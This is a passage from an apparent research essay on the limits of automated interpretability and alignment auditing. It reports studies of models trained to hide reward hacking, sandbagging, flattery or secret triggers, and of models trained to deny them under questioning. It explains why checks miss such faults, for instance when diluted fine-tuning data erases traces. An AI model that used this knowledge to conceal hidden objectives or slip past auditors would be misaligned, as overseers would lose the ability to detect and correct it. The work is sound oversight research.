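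This incentive is too weak to support a claim that something is absent. The verbalisers recover only 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations, and a single fact about a model's plans may account for very little of that variance. The researchers tested the incentive by deleting individual claims from the text. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show reliably whether a particular claim was true.

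### Copies of the subject model

Verbalisers begin as copies of the subject model, which may help them interpret it. Barez and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that a model can access information about itself that outsiders would find hard to recover. The auditing game with the invented Oxford study gives this hypothesis some support. The verbaliser sometimes named the study, even though its own training data didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the training drew out knowledge it had inherited from the model with the hidden motive. An explainer from another company would have had only the activations to work from.

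A copy can inherit faults as well as knowledge, and it is most likely to have them when the subject model has them too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the subject model has a hidden motive. A sound explainer would detect the motive 90% of the time, a compromised one never would, and neither raises false alarms. Write *d* for the overall chance that the explainer detects the motive if it exists. After a clean report, the chance that the motive exists is

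0.1 × (1 − *d*) / [0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9].

In a hypothetical comparison, an unrelated explainer has a 10% chance of being compromised whatever the subject model is like, while a copy of the subject model has an 80% chance if the subject model has the motive and no chance otherwise.

| | Unrelated explainer | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance that it is compromised | 10% | 8% |
| Chance that it detects an existing motive | 81% | 18% |
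| Chance of a motive after a clean report | 2.1% | 8.4% |

The copy is compromised slightly less often, but its clean report is worth far less.

An explainer can depend on related models in other ways. The verbalisers for Claude first learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a language model would be processing at the end of each text. The researchers accept that this "inevitably introduces unknown biases". They then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the verbaliser's claims were true, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to play the auditor, and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the auditor's reports. They checked some of the grading by hand and confirmed several findings with experiments or training data. But if Claude models share a blind spot, the ones used here probably wouldn't reveal it.

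Barez and colleagues warn that such dependence could grow. If researchers use automated interpretability to improve a model and then use that model as the next explainer, its errors may reinforce themselves while its scores go up.

One compromise is to start the explainer from an earlier version of the subject model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically start their verbalisers for Claude this way, and these seem to work on other versions of the model too, although the team hasn't studied this carefully. Such an explainer would avoid faults the subject model acquired later in training, but not those already present in the earlier version.

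### Using a weaker or different explainer

Developers could choose an explainer that is too weak to deceive them. Leike thinks that it is hard for a model to lie consistently, because it has to avoid contradicting itself under repeated questioning, and that developers can measure how well a model does this. If a small model did badly on such a test, people might reasonably use it without asking another model to inspect it. That would shorten the regress, provided the small model wasn't hiding its ability during the test.

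Weaker explainers also write worse descriptions. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, descriptions from an explainer with eight billion parameters scored below those from larger models. A model too weak to carry out a sophisticated deception may also fail to recognise one.

An explainer from another developer is useful mainly because it is more independent of the subject model. It is less likely to share a backdoor that someone planted in that model, although both models may have learned from much of the same web text. But people would then have to trust the other developer's training process, so the regress would be no shorter.

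Either explainer could give a reviewer a useful lead. If it reports that a feature makes the subject model skip certificate checks, she can investigate that feature even if she doesn't trust the explainer. But she can't tell whether a report of no danger means that the subject model is safe or that the explainer missed a danger.

### Claims that an intervention can test

An experiment can stop the regress for some claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions that included a formula rewarding even answers, then, as the user, asked it for an odd number. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model represented the reward internally. To test this, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text and converted the difference into a change in the model's activations. The model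 then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change in activations had less effect.

The even answers were sensitive to small details of the set-up and apparently didn't reproduce on the public version of the model. But accepting the result doesn't require trusting the verbaliser, because anyone with the answers can count the odd numbers. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis, and therefore as weak evidence, until it has passed a human or causal check.

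Reviewers still have to place some trust in an AI agent if it chooses the experiment, writes the code and reports the result. They can check the code and run it again, but not for millions of features.

The more serious limitation is that an experiment needs a definite claim to test. If the claim is that a feature makes the model skip certificate checks, the reviewer can switch the feature off and look for a change. The claim that a feature is harmless covers every possible input, and she can test only some of them. For example, the feature described earlier makes the model skip the check for Northgate Freight. She could switch it off during 10,000 coding tasks that never mention the company, see no difference, and wrongly conclude that it was harmless. Experiments also can't test an effect that the explainer left out and nobody else suspected.

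### Comparing several explainers

Barez and colleagues suggest generating each explanation several times, possibly with different explainer models, and reviewing cases where the explanations are inconsistent. Suppose three explainers each mislabel one in ten of the 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, and their errors are independent. At least one explainer would be right and at least one wrong on 27% of the features, or about 9.2 million. Reviewing these at five minutes each would take about 425 person-years, compared with 1,600 for the whole dictionary. All three explainers would be wrong about 34,000 features, and human reviewers would never see those where the wrong labels matched.

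In practice the errors won't be independent. For instance, if all three explainers receive the same 20 examples of the certificate feature, all three will miss Northgate Freight. A reader commenting on Leike's 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved* argues more generally that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other's work, and that closely related models wouldn't provide this protection. Leike suggests having models replicate interesting results many times. That would catch random errors, but repeated runs of one model are likely to repeat its systematic ones.

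Different methods are probably more independent of each other than different language models are. For example, attribution graphs supported part of the verbaliser's account of the false calculator result. But an auditor who accepted only findings that two methods agreed on would have rejected the verbaliser's main success in the auditing game, because the sparse autoencoder didn't reveal the motive.

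Comparing explainers shortens the regress because people have fewer descriptions to check, but they still need evidence that the explainers don't share errors. An auditor looking for a danger can begin with one explainer's report, even if the others found nothing. To claim that there is no danger, she needs every explainer to find nothing and a reason to think at least one of them could have detected one.

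Barez and colleagues also describe using agents to detect deceptive explanations by other agents, or "AI to catch AI". This may catch some deception, but it doesn't solve the trust problem, because somebody has to trust the detecting agents too.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

He told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that he expected this to hold for many tasks, "including alignment research". People often overlook bugs in code but can usually recognise one once someone points it out. A model that finds bugs better than people do can therefore help them even if they don't trust it. Similarly, an explainer might show a reviewer a feature, three prompts that activate it, and the vulnerable code that results. She might need only minutes to confirm the finding, which would end the regress.

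Filan objected that people may reward critiques that merely sound good. A model trained on their judgements would help them find more such critiques, and each round of training could make the problem worse. Leike called this a valid concern and wanted to measure it by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether the method flagged it.

Filan also suggested a possible solution. An AI system might find it easier to convince people that bad work is good than that good work is bad. If so, a report of danger would deserve more trust than an all-clear.

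A claim that a model has no dangerous features is also harder to check than a claim that it has one. A reviewer can examine a reported feature directly, but checking that there are none requires repeating the search, unless the claim comes with something like a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify.

### How much people would still have to read

Barez and colleagues rate both automated interpretability and self-reports low on robustness to deception. They give a high rating only to trying to fully understand a model's mechanisms, but they consider this hard to scale. For high-stakes decisions, they want automated systems to cover the many features while people set criteria, examine worrying cases and draw conclusions.

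Leike is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*. He considers automated auditing the best available measure of alignment, though "very imperfect". In this method, one model tries to make the subject model misbehave, and another judges the transcripts. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025. He argues that developers need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well, rather than having to align a superhuman system themselves. Since the model would be working in their own field, they could "read and understand" what it did. The regress would then end with the people who check this first automated researcher, which would work out how to align more capable systems.

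Leike doesn't think current methods would work the same way once people no longer understand what a model is doing. He says improving the model would then be like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He reports that Anthropic's research on overseeing tasks that are hard to judge made little progress in 2025, despite a lot of effort.

Even if an automated researcher is only at human level, the argument requires people to read enough of its work. Leike writes that Claude already does most of the transcript reading in his field of research at Anthropic. In the 2023 interview with Filan, he expected automated alignment research to amount to the work of millions of people and said "there's no way you'll be able to look at all of it". Feature descriptions already present the same problem, since a reviewer who can understand almost any one of them still could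 never read all 34 million.

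## What people can establish by checking a sample

A team that can't read all 34 million feature descriptions can still read some of them and use the result to judge the rest. Barez and colleagues make this the starting point of five proposed guardrails for automated interpretability:

1. People review a random share of the explanations, for example 5%, covering different types of feature and levels of difficulty. They don't know which explanations came up at random, which ones an automated check has flagged, and which have already passed a check.
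2. The pipeline generates explanations several times under different conditions, and tests a fraction of them by intervening on the model.
3. Auditors plant features whose activation patterns should mislead the pipeline, and see whether they do.
4. The pipeline gives its confidence in each explanation and an estimated error rate for all of them. Auditors also run it on features that people already understand.
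5. Regulators keep untested explanations apart from validated ones, require analyses that others can reproduce, and re-examine old results when the pipeline or the model changes.

Software does the routine work, including ranking the features and circuits it finds, while people adjust the ranking and investigate failures. The pipeline also needs explicit rules for when to call in a person, such as when it finds a possible mechanism behind a safety-relevant concept.

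A large developer could afford to review 5% of the descriptions, though that figure is only an example. At five minutes per description and $50 an hour, reviewing these 1.7 million descriptions would take about 79 person-years and cost $7.1 million. It is less obvious how much the developer would learn.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose people check 1,000 descriptions at random, which takes about 83 hours, and find no mistakes. If a share *p* of all the descriptions is wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

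(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003.

The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the descriptions are wrong. That would be a good result for two weeks' work, but up to about 102,000 of the 34 million descriptions could still be wrong, and any one of those could conceal a backdoor.

A real sample will probably contain errors. If 100 of the 1,000 descriptions are wrong, the error rate is probably between 8% and 12%, which means roughly 2.8 to 4 million mistakes in the dictionary. A developer could still use this estimate to compare two explainers, or to decide whether the descriptions are good enough to search.

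Finding a rare danger takes a much larger sample. If reviewers read a random share *f* of the dictionary, they miss a particular feature with probability 1 − *f*, and they miss all of *k* particular features with probability about (1 − *f*)^*k*.

| Share of the dictionary read | Person-years | Chance of missing a single dangerous feature | Chance of missing all of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 descriptions | 0.05 | 99.997% | 99.97% |
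| 5% | 79 | 95% | 60% |
| 26% | 410 | 74% | 5% |
| 95% | 1,500 | 5% | almost 0 |

Random sampling can measure the average quality of the descriptions, but it is unlikely to catch rare dangers. If the model has one dangerous feature, a 5% sample will probably not include it, however carefully people read. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, they would have to read 95% of the dictionary, which is nearly as much work as reading all of it. Even if they found no wrong descriptions in a 5% sample, the dictionary could still plausibly contain up to 58, because a sample of that size would miss all 58 about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.05).

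These figures also assume that a reviewer recognises every mistake in the sample. If she noticed only half of them, a clean sample of 1,000 would allow an error rate of 0.6%, or about 204,000 wrong descriptions. She couldn't notice some mistakes at all. She would approve the description of the feature that responds to both forum posts about certificate warnings and one company's code, because she would see the same 20 posts as the explainer.

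### What the reviewer has in front of her

Reviewers usually judge whether a description fits a neuron or feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example of what this leaves out. Six images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active only on the three pets. A reviewer who sees only those three images will find that "pet" and "animal" both fit perfectly.

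She could instead start from the description and check whether the neuron is active on every image that matches it. This rules out "animal", but "dog" and "cat" now score as high as "pet". A better measure is the number of images that both match the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. "Pet" then scores 1, "dog" 0.67, "animal" 0.5 and "cat" 0.33.

The same study tested 18 measures that researchers use or could use for this purpose. It either removed half of the correct labels at random, to mimic a description that is too narrow, or added extra labels, to mimic one that is too broad. A usable measure should give a lower score in both cases, and only five did. Those that failed included scoring only the strongest activations and mixing strong activations with a few random ones, which is how OpenAI graded the descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons.

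The measures that passed need labels for inputs of every kind, and these labels are expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three paid raters label a whole set of images for one description of one neuron would cost about $600. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, also gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard".

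An error rate of 13% is especially harmful when the concept is rare. If 10 images out of 10,000 show a lizard, a single rater will correctly identify about nine of them but will also mislabel about 1,300 other images as showing one. Taking the majority vote of three raters reduces the error rate to 4.6% if their mistakes are independent, but that still leaves about 460 false positives. A safety reviewer looking for a rare trigger would have the same problem.

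### Choosing where to look

A random sample of images will often contain no lizards, so it can't show how a neuron responds to them. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore choose images that strongly activate the neuron and that SigLIP, an image model that takes little compute to run, rates as likely to contain the concept. To correct for this choice, they multiply each result by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the chance of picking image *x* at random and *q*(*x*) is the chance of picking it with their method. An image that their method is 50 times as likely to pick counts for one-fiftieth as much.

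This method reached the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels. Together with a better way of combining the raters' answers, it reduced the cost of a large comparison from $108,000 to $720.

The method depends on SigLIP's predictions. Every image has at least a small chance of selection, so the estimate is right on average even when the predictions are bad. But if the predictions miss the few images that matter, an auditor's single sample probably won't include them.

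Reviewers can choose features in a similar way. Suppose an automated screen flags 34,000 of the 34 million features as possibly dangerous, and has an 80% chance of flagging any feature that is dangerous. A reviewer who reads all the flagged features will miss a given dangerous feature 20% of the time. A random 5% sample of all the features would miss it 95% of the time and take 50 times as much reading. If there are ten dangerous features and the screen's mistakes are independent, the reviewer using the screen has a one in ten million chance of missing all ten.

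This is a large improvement, but it depends on the 80% figure, which she can't check by reading the flagged features. If she also reads 1,000 unflagged features and finds nothing dangerous, then by the earlier calculation up to 0.3% of the unflagged features, again about 102,000, could still be dangerous. The screen could also miss all ten dangerous features if its mistakes aren't independent.

Auditors can measure the screen better by planting features. If they plant 50 and the screen flags every one, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of features like those. They still wouldn't know whether a real backdoor would look like the planted ones, a problem that also arises in auditing games.

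### Switching a feature off

A causal check tests what a feature does by switching it off or turning it up and comparing the model's outputs. The researcher repeats the test with an unrelated feature, since almost any large disturbance changes the output somewhat. If the description is "refuses requests for malware" and switching the feature off makes no difference to those refusals, either the description is wrong or another part of the model also causes the refusals.

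*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) develops detailed checks of this kind for one small task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the language model GPT-2 Small should continue with "Mary". The researchers measured how much more probable the model made "Mary" than "John" by taking the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. This difference averaged about 3.3 over their prompts.

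For a part of the model with activations *a*, they computed a vector for each possible recipient:

*u*(Mary) = average of *a* when the recipient is Mary − average of *a* over all prompts.

They made vectors for the giver and for the order of the names in the same way. Adding the relevant vectors to the overall average *ā* gives an approximation *â* of the activations on any prompt. The researchers could then run three tests:

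- **Sufficiency.** They replaced *a* with *â*. If the model still preferred the right name, the vectors contained the information it needed.
- **Necessity.** They replaced *a* with *ā* + (*a* − *â*), which removes what the vectors describe and keeps everything else. If the preference disappeared, the leftover part was not enough for the task.
- **Control.** They subtracted the vector for one name, added the vector for another, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly.

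In equivalent tests, some sparse autoencoders trained on sentences from this task allowed edits about as precise as those made with the hand-built vectors. This is good evidence that an autoencoder can find features the model uses.

To build the vectors, however, Makelov and colleagues had to know which facts about a sentence mattered. They took these facts from an earlier study of the same circuit and found that the choice was crucial. They warn that identifying such facts may take substantial effort for every new task, although checking only a few facts in a few places reduces it. The facts for the task in their example are two names and their order, but nobody has an equivalent list for deceiving a user.

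AI agents can do some of this work. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 studied attention heads and other components of known circuits. It could look at what a head attended to, replace a component's output with its output on another prompt, and write new prompts to test its ideas. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component, over four or five rounds of experiments.

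At the same rate, checking 34 million features would take about 480 million calls. If each call cost ten cents, which is only a guess, checking the whole dictionary would cost $48 million, about a third of what it would cost to pay people to read it once. A 5% sample would cost $2.4 million. But someone would still have to determine whether the agent interprets the results correctly.

### Marking agents against experts

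Researchers can test an agent by giving it circuits that experts have already explained and comparing its explanations with theirs. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* did this for six published analyses and used GPT-5 to match each of the agent's explanations to an expert one. The agent seemed competitive with the experts, but so did a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments.

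Some of the experts' answers were doubtful, though. One analysis described an attention head in the small open model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. When the researchers tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejected the label would have lost marks, although it would arguably have been right.

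Claude had also memorised some of the answers. Without any experimental data, it could list the attention heads in the Mary-and-John circuit and say what each was supposed to do. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering the circuit too. Claude hadn't mentioned recognising the task while working on it, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, so a reader could easily have taken its reports for discoveries. On another task, Claude could guess an algorithm similar to the published one.

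To see how much Claude relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled versions of them. Its accuracy hardly changed at moderate levels of scrambling but fell substantially once the scrambled share went above 70%, so Claude did use the data. Its accuracy may have held steady until then because it remembered the answer or because it could still make out the pattern.

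These problems affect the safeguard of testing a pipeline on features people already understand. A language model is most likely to have read about the best-known examples, and a pipeline that scores well on them may not do as well on a new model's features.

The paper proposes a measure that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should make little difference to the model's output. One set of weights in each head (KQ) determines which tokens it attends to, and another (OV) determines what information it passes on. The researchers swap each set separately and define the distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ as

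*d*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ [√JSD(KQ) + √JSD(OV)],

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's probabilities for the next token.

They then score how an agent has grouped the heads. If a head's average distance is *a* to the others in its group and *b* to the nearest other group, it scores (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*). Good groupings score close to 1, and a negative score means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

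| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Tracking what is in which box | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The agent did better than chance on every task, but on average it never did as well as the experts. Its results also varied a lot between runs, and its best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16. The measure could help someone choose between runs, but it ignores the content of the explanations, so an agent that grouped the right heads together would get the same score even if it described them all wrongly. The paper presents the method as a proof of concept that leaves several of the pitfalls unsolved.

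### High scores for random networks

Automated scores for feature descriptions can also fail to distinguish a trained network from one that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and versions with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing, the test in which a model judges whether the right words are marked.

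The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smaller models. A control that represented each word by fresh random noise every time it appeared scored close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

A random network still responds to the same word in a consistent way, which is probably why the scores were so high. An autoencoder can find a feature for "papers" or "trainers" in such a network, and an explainer can describe it correctly. One feature in the trained model, by contrast, responded to language about economic development and business. Heap and colleagues found that features responded to a wider range of tokens in the later layers of trained models, but not in the later layers of random networks. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned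 something from a trained model, though they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing from such models.

A person checking a sample could make the same mistake. She would be right to approve "the word 'papers'" as an accurate description. But if she checked a thousand descriptions like that, she would record an error rate of zero and find out almost nothing about what the model had learned to do.

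In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In their most successful version, each feature's direction was set at random and had to stay close to that initial direction. They compared restricted and ordinary autoencoders on four standard measures.

| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Restricted autoencoder |
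|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a given concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most worrying because causal checks are supposed to catch descriptions that merely sound right. In this test, the researchers replace some of the features active on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A successful edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The edit worked as well with the restricted autoencoder as with the ordinary one.

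Keeping each direction close to where it started was a fairly loose restriction. Each could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the causal score fell to about 0.6 and the explained variance to 0.58. So the measures do respond to learning, but a high score is weaker evidence of it than researchers had assumed.

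Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, so they could count how many each autoencoder found. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Reviewers could confirm that every description in a dictionary like this was right and never come across the rare features.

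## What audits that search for a hidden fault have found

An auditor who reads a random part of the dictionary will usually miss a single dangerous feature, but she can use a lead to choose what to read. If a coding model keeps weakening one customer's software, she can start from the weak code and trace what contributed to it. If she suspects that the last round of training taught the model something bad, she can look only at what that round changed. How much she has to read then depends mainly on how good her lead is, and much less on how many features the model has.

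Researchers use auditing games, in which some people plant a fault and others look for it, to measure how well such searches work. Because the planted fault is known, they can measure how often auditors succeed and how much time and reading they need. Nobody can do the same for natural faults, because there is no list of them to check the auditors' findings against.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

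Marks and colleagues proposed these games to validate audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in how answers are graded, and then trained it to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that audited the model found the objective. The hidden motive in the verbaliser test with the invented Oxford study was of the same kind.

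This result counts against the strongest version of the objection that interpretability-based safety arguments need too much human review. Three of the four teams found the hidden fault, though no team could have read millions of features. But four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. If every team had the same chance of finding the fault, three successes out of four would be compatible with any chance between about 19% and 99%.

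Success may also depend on which methods the auditors can use. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, the hidden fault was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors who could only prompt the models could not identify which ones were sandbagging.

Better data on human auditors is hard to get. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) notes that they can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, that they vary in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is "near-impossible". Real audits also take a lot of researchers' time, and Anthropic worried that people without AI help would not keep up as companies produced more models.

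### Agents in place of the teams

Anthropic built three AI agents and tested them on models with planted faults. One of the agents, an investigator, could chat with a model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the investigator found signs in the model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it.

In the game that Marks and colleagues had given to human teams, a single investigator agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. The win rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent loop combine their findings. That is less than repetition alone might be expected to achieve. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance, at least one would win 75% of the time, although something would still have to recognise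 which one was right. Agents that fixate on the same early ideas probably aren't independent.

*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* identifies interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data as key to winning. The search engine helps considerably, and an outside auditor might not have one. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the win rates may overstate how well the agent would do on a new game.

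The other two agents relied on models' behaviour. One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it in 88% of runs. It failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours without being told what to look for. This reduced the work of searching, but a person still had to review the many potentially concerning transcripts it produced.

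### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A single game is weak evidence about auditing in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each model combined one of 14 hidden behaviours with one of two ways of planting it and one of two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off hard-coded answers to programming tests as a complete solution. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations that showed it, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder method that only showed it good denials or a harsher one that also penalised confessions.

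The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another model judged at least one of them correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits, which is more than any group of human experts could have done.

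These are some of the overall success rates:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that had the model continue many raw texts | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that forced many different openings on the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
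| A change to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the model's internals. In each, an auxiliary model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them and gives the auditing agent the results. When the agent used the same techniques without the auxiliary model, it did no better than with chat alone.

Interpretability tools helped on only some models. On the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, the five tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On both groups with the harsher training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools. The hardest models had learned from conversations and received the harsher training. On these, the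 average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

In one case, a sparse autoencoder did lead the auditing agent to the answer. The hidden behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation when the user brought up specific legislation. The agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, because features for AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. A few suggestive features were enough of a lead in those runs. But two of the helpers that only used prompts led to the answer in 15 of 16 runs.

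Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the interpretability tools helped find this behaviour, probably because the tools for reading activations used 50 generic prompts. If nobody in those prompts works at Anthropic, nothing in them should activate the part of the model that recognises such a person, just as the feature for Northgate Freight's code would look harmless on posts about certificate warnings. The agent did find the behaviour when a helper had the model write users' messages, in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Some of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger.

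### Evidence that the agent did not use

An auditor can also fail to reach the right conclusion when a tool produces the right evidence, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For the model that hard-coded test answers, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These features were closely related to the fault, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't find it. Agents never used raw-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

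Other tools distracted the agent. When the researchers altered a model's activations to make it more honest, it often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then spent its time investigating.

A model's internals also yield too much material to give an auditor unprocessed, even from only a few prompts. The autoencoder tool took the 50 strongest features at every token of its 50 prompts, which would be 50,000 entries if each prompt had 20 tokens. The researchers had a language model discard the tokens whose features shared no theme, and they needed several rounds of development to get the filters right. People have to do that development work, but only once per tool rather than once per feature.

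Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable auditor would presumably use more of the evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve. In the Anthropic researchers' case, however, a better auditor couldn't have used the missing evidence, because the tools hadn't collected it.

### Reading only what training changed

The best results for internals come from auditors who can compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a particular subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with that subject. For each of the first five tokens, they computed the average difference in the activations of the middle layer:

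*δ*(*j*) = average of [*h*(*j*) after fine-tuning − *h*(*j*) before fine-tuning],

where *j* is the position of the token. They then made *δ* readable in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to name the words it is closest to, and they added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday questions. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the first method gave words such as "culinary", and the second made the model write about recipes when someone asked for a joke.

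An agent based on GPT-5 received the lists of words, along with altered and unaltered answers to 20 questions, and had to describe what the fine-tuning had been about. The test included 33 models fine-tuned to hold false beliefs, give bad medical or financial advice, hide a secret word or, in one case, prefer cats.

| Agent | Found the broad subject | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and five questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
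| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, with 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

People could do this reading themselves. If the 40 answers average 200 words each, reading them takes about half an hour, and the word lists for five tokens add little time. A developer could do this for every version of every model without having to trust an AI auditor.

The method seems to work because of how researchers plant faults. Every text in the fine-tuning data was about the same subject, so the model learned to represent that subject even when reading unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed in one ordinary web text for every ten on the subject, the traces weakened considerably. With equal amounts, no agent's average grade rose above the minimum for identifying the broad subject. The models often still learned the false facts, though one small Llama model learned them less strongly.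 Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left few or no readable traces.

A developer trains its models on varied material, and an attacker who knew about this method could dilute the data on purpose. The method also requires an earlier version of the model without the fault for comparison. If the model learned the fault from the original web text, both versions will have it and comparing them won't reveal it.

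### Activation oracles in games and in the wild

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model's internals easier for auditors to use. An activation oracle is an activation verbaliser that answers questions. The auditor inserts some of the subject model's activations into the oracle's prompt and asks, for example, what the model is trying to hide. The researchers trained oracles on about a million examples, which involved answering questions about another model's instructions, classifying the text that model was reading, and predicting the words just before or after the activations.

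They then tried the oracles on models trained to hide information. In one test, 20 models had each been trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions in code, it scored 59%, compared with 52%. On four auditing tasks, the best oracles at least matched every earlier interpretability method, and on three of the four they matched or beat the best method of any kind. The researchers had mixed a lot of general chat into most of these models' training data, so the easy traces that Minder and colleagues found are unlikely to explain all of these results.

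A second study led by Karvonen, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. Barez and colleagues summarise it as finding that activation oracles and similar tools that use a model's internals gave agents no clear gain. In the study, an agent investigates why a model behaves in a certain way by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. The researchers turn these experiments into claims that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. One true claim is that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changes whether the model misstates the function's range. The false claims are also plausible, because the agent had thought them worth testing.

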